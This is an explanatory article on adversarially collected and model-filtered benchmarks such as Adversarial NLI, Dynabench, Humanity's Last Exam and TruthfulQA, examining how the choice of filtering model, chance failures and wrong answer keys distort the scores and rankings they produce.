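BERT scored zero in round 1 because the test set contains only items it got wrong. A worker who writes items against a single model for long enough can also learn its quirks, and the resulting items may fool few other models. So from round 2, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models that differed only in their random starting values, and sent each attempt to one of them at random. The later scores are above zero because an item that fooled one of these models might not fool the others. They are still well below the 33% expected from guessing, so most of the weaknesses the workers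 found were common to all the RoBERTa models.

Training on the new items greatly improved scores on the new tests. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI, scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the three rounds. Adding the adversarial items and a fact-checking dataset to its training data raised those scores to 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, and barely changed its scores on SNLI and MNLI.

But the model could make much of that improvement without the passages. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses, in training and testing, scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% in the three rounds, so reading the passage added less than three points in rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard the tests were. To check that the training data were sound, they trained RoBERTa on the adversarial items alone, and it still reached about 86% on MNLI. The hypothesis-only scores also show that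 annotation artefacts remain when people write items against a model. People still phrase contradictions differently, for instance by using more negation.

An expert tagged 500 items from each round, and the kinds of item changed between rounds. In round 1, 38% depended on numbers, often dates and ages, but that share had dropped sharply by round 3. The share that needed outside facts rose from 53% to 63%. The workers had evidently moved on to whatever the newest model still got wrong.

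### Dynabench

Several of the same researchers turned the procedure into an open-source website, Dynabench, which Facebook's AI research group launched in 2020. Anyone could try to fool a model in a browser, see its predictions, and look at which words had influenced them. Other people then checked the successful attempts. The platform started with four tasks:

| Task | Rounds | Items | Validated error rate |
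|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues define the validated error rate as the number of model errors that people confirmed, divided by the total number of items. They warn against comparing it across tasks, because the tasks used different models and web forms. The hate speech task also used trained analysts instead of crowd workers, and in later rounds the analysts made small edits to about half of their texts to flip the correct label.

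The 33% figure for natural language inference doesn't fit the earlier ones. Adversarial NLI supplies 169,265 of the 170,294 items, and its overall verified error rate was 9.5%. Even if the model had got all the other 1,029 items wrong, the combined rate would be about 10%. The 33% probably describes only the new fourth round, in which workers faced two models with different architectures.

Kiela and colleagues answered the objections they expected and conceded several, including that people trying to trick a model may write text nobody would write otherwise. Editing real text partly remedied this in the sentiment task, where workers who started from a sentence in a product review wrote more varied sentences than workers who started from nothing. They recommended mixing adversarial items with ordinary ones for both training and testing.

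Another risk is that progress becomes cyclical, with workers targeting the latest model's weakness while newer models lose abilities gained in earlier rounds. The proposed answer is to test every model on all past rounds, perhaps giving recent ones more weight. That also helps address the complaint that scores on a changing benchmark are not comparable. Kiela and colleagues point to the yearly machine translation contests, where researchers accept that a score on the 2016 test cannot be compared with one on the 2014 test.

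The Dynabench paper has no full answer to the worry that items written against today's models may be a poor test of tomorrow's. It argues that using several architectures at once is a reasonable substitute for future models only if the models used are already fairly good at the task. A checked item cost about $1.00 in Adversarial NLI, against $0.50 in SNLI and $0.64 in MNLI, and the price rises as models get harder to fool. The extra spending is a bet that harder items will stay useful for longer. The platform also needed tasks where a wrong answer is easy to recognise, which left out free-form writing.

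Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

### Stronger models, harder questions

Most of the question-answering items came from an experiment on how the strength of the filtering model affects what people write. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected 12,000 questions against each of three models: BiDAF, which predates large pretrained language models, then BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. All three were trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and gave exactly the right answer to 65.5%, 82.7% and 86.9% of its questions, respectively.

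The worker read a passage, wrote a question, and highlighted the words in the passage that answered it. If the F1 score between the model's answer and the worker's was above 0.4, the model won and the worker had to try again. F1 measures how much the two answers overlap. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that are in the worker's answer and the share of the worker's words that are in the model's. If the worker highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", the shares are 2/3 and 1, and F1 is 0.8.

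| Filtering model | Attempts that beat the model | People's F1 on the questions | RoBERTa's F1 after training on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 78.5 | 74.1 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 76.9 | 65.1 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 73.7 | 52.7 |

Stronger models were harder to fool, and the questions they got wrong were also harder for people. Bartolo and colleagues had three other workers try each question in the validation and test sets, and discarded it if none of them gave the writer's answer. This removed 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. Without this step, the human scores would have been even lower.

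The last column shows how quickly such a test can become outdated. Trained on SQuAD and all three new training sets, RoBERTa came within five points of people on the questions written against BiDAF, but it was still 21 points behind on the ones written against RoBERTa.

Some of the failures were specific to one trained copy of a model. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data with a different random start, it correctly answered some of the questions that the original had got wrong. Exact-match accuracy on the test sets rose from zero to 11.6% for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues suggested using several models at once, as Nie and colleagues had done.

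Training on questions written against the weaker model, BiDAF, improved RoBERTa's score on questions written against RoBERTa almost as much as training on questions written against RoBERTa did. After training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, RoBERTa had an F1 of 22.1 on the questions written against it. Training on 10,000 questions written against BiDAF raised that to 39.9, and training on the ones written against RoBERTa raised it to 41.0. RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD was 82.8 after training on SQuAD questions, but 80.0 after training on the BiDAF set and 72.1 after training on the RoBERTa set. Adding SQuAD's full training data to any of the new sets removed this loss.

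The questions also repeat less of their passages' wording. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD and two in the set written against RoBERTa. Workers beat the models by paraphrasing and by asking questions that needed several steps or outside knowledge.

### A randomised comparison

Different workers wrote SQuAD's questions, years earlier and for different pay, so the presence of a model may not explain every difference in the comparison with SQuAD. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran an experiment that separates the model's effect from these other differences. They recruited 984 workers and randomly assigned the 741 who wrote questions to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote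 questions with no model involved.

All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Workers earned a base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Those writing against a model earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so their pay doubled if it missed all five. Collecting more than 150,000 questions took seven months and cost about $50,000.

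The design also separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. Suppose two of the five questions on a passage fooled BERT. The first training set gets those two. The second gets two picked at random from the same five, whether or not they fooled BERT. The third gets two of the five that the no-model group wrote about that passage. Each set ends up with 11,330 questions about the same passages.

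Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on these sets, ten times each, and tested them on data from elsewhere. These are some of RoBERTa's exact-match scores, in percent:

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the same workers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written against RoBERTa in "Beat the AI" | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
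| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on most others. The adversarial tests include DROP, whose questions were also written by workers trying to fool a model. On 9 of 12 outside datasets, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions that had fooled it, and on six of those datasets the difference was more than 10 points.

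On the "Beat the AI" questions, nearly all of the gain came from asking workers to fool a model. Discarding their failed attempts added 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. On the ordinary tests, discarding those attempts caused more than half of the loss. Including them in the training set recovered 5.4 of the 6.4 points that RoBERTa lost on SQuAD, which is a good reason to keep failed attempts in training data.

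Part of the explanation is that workers learned what BERT was good at and avoided it. Of the 1,130 validation questions in the set that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 in the ordinary set. A few workers also broke the instructions by writing puzzles about the text itself. One worker asked for the number that is one digit less than the largest number in the passage.

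### How many rounds of progress can anyone guarantee?

Nie and colleagues hoped that the cycle of fooling a model and retraining it could go on indefinitely. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) worked out how much improvement such a cycle can guarantee under generous assumptions.

In their model, a perfect classifier exists, and the goal is to get close to it on some target distribution of items. In each round, model builders produce a classifier that errs on at most a share ε of the current data. Writers then find all of this classifier's errors and sample evenly from them. The next round's data mix the starting data with the errors from every earlier round, in equal parts. The final prediction is the majority vote of all the classifiers.

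Three rounds reduce the error from ε to order ε². We can see why if we assume the starting data match the target distribution.

- The first classifier is wrong on a set of items *E₁*, which makes up at most ε of the target.
- Half of the second round's data come from *E₁*. The second classifier errs on at most ε of the whole mixture, so on at most 2ε of *E₁*. The two classifiers are therefore both wrong on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of the target. By the same reasoning, the second classifier's own errors, *E₂*, make up at most 2ε of the target.
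- The third round's data have three equal parts, so the third classifier errs on at most 3ε of *E₁* and 3ε of *E₂*. It shares at most 3ε² with the first classifier and 3ε × 2ε = 6ε² with the second.

The vote fails only where at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error is at most

$$2\varepsilon^2+3\varepsilon^2+6\varepsilon^2=11\varepsilon^2$$

If each classifier errs on 1% of its data, the vote errs on at most 0.11% of the target.

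More rounds don't improve the guarantee. As the mixture gains parts, each part shrinks, and a classifier with a small overall error can fail on a larger share of any one part. In the tenth round, an error of ε on the whole mixture allows an error of up to 10ε on the part from any earlier round. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, and any way of weighting the data and the votes, there is a case where the vote's error stays at or above ε²/8. This is a worst-case result, and a particular benchmark might do better.

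So they also ran simulations on the photo collection CIFAR-10 and on SNLI. They kept only items that a base model had already classified correctly, which made zero error possible, and simulated 100 sequences of rounds on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI. The error of the vote levelled off above zero on both datasets. Sequences that started badly tended to stay bad, however many rounds followed.

A more elaborate scheme runs the three-round process three times, mixing errors from earlier runs into the start of each later one, and combines the three results by vote. This reduces the error to the order of ε³ but requires nine rounds of model building. Shirali and colleagues show that the guarantee cannot go below ε³/2.

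Wrong labels make things worse. Suppose a share δ of the items, larger than ε, have random labels. No classifier can learn those items, so the writers keep finding them. Within a number of rounds that depends on δ/ε, these items make up a substantial part of the data, and new classifiers lose accuracy on everything else. Real writers are less thorough than those in the theory, but they also tend to find items whose correct answer is in doubt.

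These results show a limit to how much repeated collection can improve the models trained on the data, but not whether a test from the tenth round is worse at distinguishing two models than one from the third.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam also tested questions against live models, but did not retrain the models on them. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics from over 500 institutions, wrote questions in their own fields. Each question needed a worked solution and a short, checkable answer that a quick web search would not turn up. A $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and everyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

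Before submission, each question went to a panel of models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with o1-mini and o1-preview added for questions without images. Contributors could not submit a question that the models could answer. On multiple-choice questions, which are 24% of the final set, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the contributor to revise the question, for instance by adding more options.

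The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then gave each question one to three reviews and helped its writer improve it. In a second round, the organisers and trained expert reviewers approved the best questions. The public exam has 2,500 questions, fewer than one in five of those the models got wrong. The organisers also keep a private set to detect models that have memorised the public one. Despite this reviewing, later audits disputed many of the answers.

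When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These models had failed the same questions before, but they scored above zero because a model's answers vary between attempts and it sometimes guesses right. Phan and colleagues chose not to run the filter again, and warned that small differences near zero mean little. The newer o3-mini, which was not used in the filtering, scored 13.4% on the questions without images.

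*Humanity's Last Exam* called it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Models without web search or other tools seem to have missed that date. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led these models with 46.9%. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best score in late 2026 is probably higher. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in November on HLE-Diamond, whose name suggests that it is a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, as GPQA Diamond is of GPQA.

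## How the choice of filtering model changes scores and rankings

On Humanity's Last Exam, the newer o3-mini outscored the models that had screened the questions. Some of that lead probably reflects greater ability, but some may exist only because the screening removed every question those models could answer at the time. Separating the two requires a larger experiment, like the one Phang and colleagues ran in 2021, in which many different models each filter the same corpus into a hard subset and every model is then tested on every subset.

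### Eighteen filtering models on four datasets

The 18 language models date from 2018 to 2021 and range from about 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each served both as a filter and as a model being tested. Of the four datasets, SNLI and MNLI test natural language inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

AFLite normally trains its simple classifiers on the same items that it prunes, so the items in a test set would influence one another's chances of staying in. Phang and colleagues changed the procedure to prevent this:

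1. Train the filtering model on a small part of the training data, then compute its embeddings of the other training items and of the test items.
2. In each round, train 64 linear classifiers on random selections of the training items, and prune the training items in the usual way.
3. Let the same classifiers predict the answers to the test items, and delete every test item that at least 75% of them get right.

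The third step has no cap on deletions, and with most filtering models, the first round removed more than half of the test items. For scoring, the researchers trained fresh copies of all 18 models on the ordinary training data and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Stronger filtering models produced harder subsets for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, where chance is 33%. SNLI scores also collapsed. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest filters, perhaps because these datasets were already harder for the models and the filters could remove fewer items.

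The weakest models were the exception, scoring slightly higher on MNLI, SNLI and SocialIQA as the filters got stronger. Weak models rely on rules of thumb. A weak filter deletes the items that fit those rules and keeps the ones that break them, so the weakest models score below chance. A stronger filter can also solve many of the rule-breaking items, so it deletes those too, and the weakest models' scores rise.

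### Noise or bias?

The ranking of the 18 models changed with the filter, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. This could mean that filtered tests are unreliable for comparing models, but Phang and colleagues also give a less worrying explanation. A strong filter leaves mostly items that are hard for every model, so all the scores move towards chance and small differences decide the ranking. On MNLI and SNLI, scores converged to between about 35% and 45%.

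On a subset of 1,000 items, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If eighteen models were spread evenly between 35% and 45%, neighbours would be about 0.6 points apart, so chance alone would swap the ranks of many of them. On MNLI, the top of the ranking was fragile even before filtering, because the four best models were within 0.6 points of each other. On Cosmos QA, the four best were spread over 4.4 points, and the stronger models mostly stayed ahead whichever model did the filtering.

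Noise can't fully explain the changes in ranking. Phang and colleagues also checked how each model's rank changed when the filter came from the same pretrained model. All but the weakest models, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. Random reshuffling would have moved some of the middle-ranked models up, but none rose. So the filter is biased against its own base model, even though the copy that took the test was trained separately.

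### Items that people disagree about

Each test item in SNLI and MNLI has five human labels, so researchers can check what kind of item the filters tend to keep. The dataset builders accepted an item only if at least three of the five annotators agreed, so average agreement cannot fall below 60%.

| Filtering model | Its accuracy on the full MNLI test | Annotator agreement on the MNLI items kept | Annotator agreement on the SNLI items kept |
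|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| MiniBERTa (smallest) | 60.2% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Base | 82.7% | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| ELECTRA-Large | 90.3% | 73.5% | 72.1% |
| DeBERTa v3 Large (strongest) | 90.8% | 73.2% | 73.2% |

About 4.4 of the five annotators agree on a typical item in the full MNLI test, compared with about 3.7 for the items that the strongest filter kept. Agreement on the items deleted in the first round was about 90% whichever model did the filtering. Subset size doesn't explain the trend, because stronger filters did not consistently keep fewer items on these two datasets.

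An item on which people disagree may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the labels alone don't show which. Phang and colleagues suggest keeping such items, collecting more human labels for them, and scoring models on how well they predict the whole spread of answers. Accuracy counts only the majority label, so it is a poor way to score an item on which annotators split three to two.

### The same pattern in questions people wrote

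Phang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on items that people wrote to fool a model. They trained their models on SNLI and MNLI, then scored them on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. In round 1, where the filtering model was BERT-Large, about half the models did no better than chance, and the stronger ones did clearly better. In rounds 2 and 3, where the filtering model was RoBERTa-Large, only the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance, and RoBERTa-Large itself scored well below it.

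Nie and colleagues had rotated several RoBERTa models to prevent that last result, but RoBERTa still scored worse than guessing, even in a copy that other researchers had trained on other data.

After training on SQuAD, nearly all of the 18 models scored an F1 above 20 on the questions from *Beat the AI*, usually called AdversarialQA, and all of them scored lower on questions written against a stronger model. Only two of the 18, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were filtering models for these datasets, which is too few for a firm conclusion about how much adversarial collection lowers the score of the model it targets.

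### What a hard subset measures

The simplest filter makes the mechanism easy to see. It keeps the items that one model, *F*, gets wrong. Any other model's score on the hard subset is then

$$1-\frac{P(\text{both models wrong})}{P(F\text{ wrong})}$$

If another model's errors were independent of *F*'s, filtering would not change its score on average. A model that scores 80% on the source would also score about 80% on the items *F* got wrong. The subset is harder than the source for another model only to the extent that the model tends to fail on the same items as *F*.

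Suppose a source has 1,000 items and the filtering model *F* gets 800 of them right. Model A is a close relative of *F*, and model B was trained on different data by a different developer.

| | Right on the 800 items that *F* solves | Right on the 200 items that *F* misses | Score on the source | Score on the hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 780 | 50 | 83% | 25% |
| Model B | 690 | 110 | 80% | 55% |

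Model A leads model B by 3 points on the source but trails it by 30 on the hard subset. A is good at the same things as the filtering model *F*, so the filter deleted the items where A was better than B. A reader who sees only the hard subset would conclude that B is much better. The hard-subset score depends on both a model's ability and how much its errors differ from *F*'s.

Real models' errors partly overlap. Most models fail on obscure facts or long calculations. Other errors come from training data or a design shared only within one model family, and some come from the random start of a single training run. Errors from the random start are the smallest group in *Beat the AI*, where retrained copies of a model still missed more than 80% of the questions that the original had missed. AFLite uses embeddings instead of answers, but the effect is similar because two models that start from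 the same weights tend to place the same items close together.

### ImageNet-A

Image classification shows what happens as newer models become less like the filtering model. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) built ImageNet-A, a test of 7,500 photographs chosen to fool ResNet-50, then a very widely used image classifier. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, leaving out pairs that are easy to confuse, such as two breeds of terrier, and downloaded photographs of each from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

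Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of every photograph. The filter deleted a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Some mistakes, such as classifying a Persian cat as a lynx, recurred often, so the researchers kept at most 15 photographs of each mistake. Finally, they selected clear photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter, 1,452 remained after the cap, and 80 were included in the test.

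Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. DenseNet-121, which had no part in the filtering, scored about 2%, while ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same categories. The team concluded that the photographs reliably fool models that weren't used in the filtering, and that image models share weaknesses. They also measured the distance between the embeddings of different sets of pictures. It was 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between either of them and ImageNet-A. But ImageNet-A's photographs also came from different websites than ImageNet's, so this distance doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

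Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image models. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5%, with 200 categories), so the test barely separated them. Above ResNet-50's level, every extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

Scores followed a different pattern on new test sets built without a filter. On ImageNetV2, which repeats the original ImageNet collection process as closely as possible, models lost fewer points at first, but later models were slow to recover them. The best result only cut the loss from 8.6 points to 7.5. Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder test, citing SWAG, where BERT came close to human accuracy within two months.

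The early scores of 2% were therefore a poor guide to how long the test would last. Part of the steep rise above ResNet-50 is real progress, since those models are also better on ordinary pictures, and part may come from their being less like ResNet-50. Separating the two would require comparing models with equal ImageNet scores, some closely related to ResNet-50 and some not.

### TruthfulQA

For language models, the question came up with *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), whose main finding was that larger models did worse. Its 817 questions each invite a common misconception, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers tested their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly over several random attempts, leaving 437 filtered questions. They then used what they had learned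 to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

The best model in the study, GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. In most model families, the largest model was the least truthful. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training on human text, which larger models imitate better, including the false beliefs it contains.

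The filter offers a rival explanation. If we delete the questions that the largest GPT-3 gets right and leave in the ones that smaller versions get right, the largest will look worse than it is. Lin and colleagues answer this in several ways:

- GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models similar to GPT-3, played no part in the filtering, and the largest of them was still 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.
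- When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they usually do. The form of the questions was therefore not what tripped them up.
- Rewording the questions without changing their meaning barely altered the scores.

The first answer is weaker than it looks, because GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on data similar to GPT-3's, and the largest of them probably resemble the filtering model more than the small ones. The other two answers make it unlikely that the filter mostly picked up quirks of phrasing. But such a bias could also involve meaning, and Lin and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule that out.

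*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that two later models from the GPT-3 line, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, did significantly better on the unfiltered half of the test than on the filtered half. A bias against models related to the filtering model could explain this, but so could the unfiltered questions being easier. Scores for unrelated models on both halves would help to distinguish the two explanations.

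The paper's method is to write new questions that match an existing benchmark, then check whether models do worse on them because they have seen the old ones. The researchers could not do this for the filtered half of TruthfulQA because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 model that did the filtering, so they used only the unfiltered questions. Benchmark builders who filter with a commercial model may be unable to extend or repeat their work a few years later.

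### A filter that barely mattered

In the medical test *MedPRMBench*, by contrast, the filtering model's errors had little to do with those of the models under test. Items qualified for its hard subset if GPT-4o-mini had always failed the original question, the planted error left the final answer unchanged, and each faulty step contained only one type of error. The subset consists of the 700 qualifying items with the lowest severity scores.

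Models earn credit for recognising both faulty and correct steps. The nine frontier models lost an average of 1.5 points on the subset, ranging from no loss for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 3.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the top three on the full test, and they kept that order on the subset.

This is unsurprising given the formula above, since the filter tested a different skill from the benchmark and there is no strong reason for the errors to coincide. The severity condition also helped little, because only 174 of the 6,500 planted errors count as minor or moderate under the builders' rules. At least 526 of the 700 "low-severity" items are therefore labeled major or critical.

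The scores are only weak evidence of family bias. The two OpenAI models lost 2.4 points on average and the other seven lost about 1.3, but a Google model lost the most, and the differences are small.

### Panels and outsiders

Phang and colleagues propose filtering with a varied panel of models, or building a subset with each model and weighting the results, but they didn't test either idea. They expect a panel to penalize any one model less, though it would take much more computing. They don't expect it to fix the tendency to select disputed items, since that appeared with every filter they tried.

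A filtering panel has to be varied to be useful. Using several copies of RoBERTa did not stop Adversarial NLI from being unusually hard for RoBERTa, and half of MMLU-Pro's panel came from the Llama 2 family. Even a varied panel gives an advantage to models outside it. Keeping only the items that every member fails makes comparisons among members fairer, but it does not remove that advantage.

The cheaper remedy is to leave the filtering model out of the results. Phang and colleagues advise against using its score to show how difficult the benchmark is, and recommend scoring a wide range of other models. Their experiment suggests also excluding any model built on the same base model. The shared base was easy to identify in their experiment because both models started from the same published weights. It is harder to identify among commercial models, whose developers often disclose little about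 how one was derived from another. A benchmark builder with money left can check more directly by filtering the original source again with an unrelated model and seeing whether the ranking holds.

### AdvScore

Another remedy is to compare models with people, because a model may fail an item due to a weakness of models or because the item is hard for everyone. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposes AdvScore, a measure that is high when skilled people get an item right and skilled models don't.

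It builds on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method gives every test-taker *i* a skill $\beta_i$ and every item *j* a difficulty $\theta_j$, and estimates the probability of a correct answer as

$$p_{ij}=\sigma\big(\gamma_j(\beta_i-\theta_j)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The discriminability $\gamma_j$ sets how quickly the probability changes as skill moves away from that point. An ambiguous question has a value close to zero, because skilled and unskilled people do about equally well on it. The AdvScore of an item is

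$$\frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

The margin $\mu_j$ is the probability that a typical skilled person gets the item right minus the probability that a typical skilled model does, where skilled means above the average of their own group. The discount $\delta_j$ is larger when the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly, which may mean that the question is badly posed. The bonus $\kappa_j$ rewards items that separate strong test-takers from weak ones, and equals $1-e^{-\gamma_j}$ when $\gamma_j$ is positive.

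On an item with difficulty 0 and discriminability 1, people with a skill of 1 have a 73% chance of answering correctly and models with a skill of −1 have a 27% chance, a margin of 0.46. With a discount of 0.05 and a bonus of 0.63, the item scores about 0.72. If newer models reach a skill of 1, the margin and the score fall to zero. If they reach a skill of 2, the score falls to about −0.23.

Sung and colleagues applied this to four question sets, with thousands of human answers and ten models released up to 2024:

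| Dataset | Margin | Bonus | Discount | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, their own trivia questions | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe, trivia questions written to fool a model | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2, claims to judge true or false | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| BamBoogle, questions that combine two facts | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

TrickMe had the highest score with the models of 2020 and then dropped sharply. FM2 and BamBoogle have had negative scores since 2022, meaning skilled models outperform skilled people on them. AdvQA declined least, but its builders also designed the measure. Its writers had also worked against the weaker models of spring 2023, with expert editors checking their questions. These results only cover models up to GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the 182 AdvQA questions may no longer favour people.

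AdvScore helps with filter bias because the people and most of the models it uses had no part in the selection. But it averages over models, so it can miss a test that is unfair to one family of models. Its item-by-item comparison of people and models is also more limited than it seems, because the formula puts everyone on a single scale of skill. If people rank above models on that scale, the margin is positive for every item with a positive discriminability, so a set that mixes questions only people can answer with questions only models can answer would not show up as a mixture. AdvScore also needs answers from human experts. For a test like Humanity's Last Exam, that would mean finding specialists in every field who had not already seen the questions.

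## Chance failures and wrong answer keys among the selected items

A filtering model can be marked wrong on an item because the item is hard for it, because it slipped on an item it usually solves, or because it answered correctly but the answer key is wrong or the question is unclear. The filter uses only the mark, so it keeps the item in all these cases. Because it deletes the items the model got right, the hard subset has a larger share of hard items than the source, but also a larger share of chance failures and wrong answer keys, which the builder did not want.

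### Unlucky misses

Suppose a source has 1,000 items. The filtering model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. On a single attempt, it will miss about 50 of the easier items and 400 of the harder ones. The filter keeps these 450, so the model's score on them is zero. If the same model tries them again, it will solve about 45 of the 50 easier items and 80 of the 400 harder ones, scoring 28% although the model has not changed.

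A result extreme enough to get an item selected is often partly luck, and that luck does not carry over to the next attempt. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If the builder keeps only items that the model misses three times in a row, about 256 harder items survive and, on average, less than one easier item. On a fourth attempt the model scores 20%, its true success rate on the harder items. Three attempts are enough here because the two groups are so far apart. More generally, if *s* is the model's chance of solving an item, its expected score on the items it has just missed *k* times is

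$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s(1-s)^k]}{\mathbb{E}[(1-s)^k]}$$

If the items' success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the items missed on all *k* attempts would have an average success rate of 1/(*k* + 2), which is 33% after one miss, 20% after three and still 6% after sixteen.

The effect persists even after a model has missed a problem many times. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, 128 times on each of 60 AIME problems. It never solved 25 of them. They then ran the same model another 128 times, with no training in between, and it solved 7 of those 25, each exactly once. Across 110 such comparisons, the unchanged model solved 17.6% of the problems it had never solved before. They were checking claims that models can improve themselves, and one common criterion would have counted these lucky successes as new abilities.

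A model that misses a problem 128 times in a row may still be able to solve it, because those misses rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above 2.3%. By the same calculation, 16 misses rule out only rates above 17%, and 3 misses rule out only rates above 63%.

Xu and colleagues also selected problems by difficulty, then measured the model again to keep chance in the selection runs from biasing their results. They ran the model eight times on each of 10,999 problems and kept the 1,163 that it solved roughly half the time. When they ran it 128 more times on each of those, fewer had solve rates near one half than the first eight attempts had suggested. They used only the new runs as the baseline for their comparisons. Someone building a hard subset can likewise score the filtering model on a fresh run instead of the one used to choose the items.

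AI agents often get different results when they repeat the same test. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times on 32 combinations of coding scenario and user persona. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. It failed each of those 16 at least once in five runs, so an average run included at least three of them among its failures, plus the one it always failed. If a builder filtered on a single run, the model would sometimes pass at least three quarters of the items in a typical hard subset. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a 200-question test for agents that operate a scientific simulator, GPT-5.1 answered 59% of the questions correctly in some of its four runs and incorrectly in others.

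The models that screened the questions in Humanity's Last Exam still scored above zero on them, a milder version of the same effect. The rule for multiple-choice questions may have contributed, because a panel could do worse than guessing on average and still include a model that was right the first time. The scores were at most 8%, far below the 28% in the example, partly because several models screened each question, so fewer questions got through by chance.

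There is a good argument for Phan and colleagues' decision not to run the filter again. If a model sometimes reaches the recorded answer, that answer is probably right, so a second round of filtering would mostly have deleted sound questions.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and that the filtering model solves 90% of the correctly keyed items and never matches a wrong key. It misses 97 of the 970 correctly keyed items and all 30 of the items with wrong keys. The hard subset then has 127 items, and 24% of them have wrong keys, up from 3% in the source.

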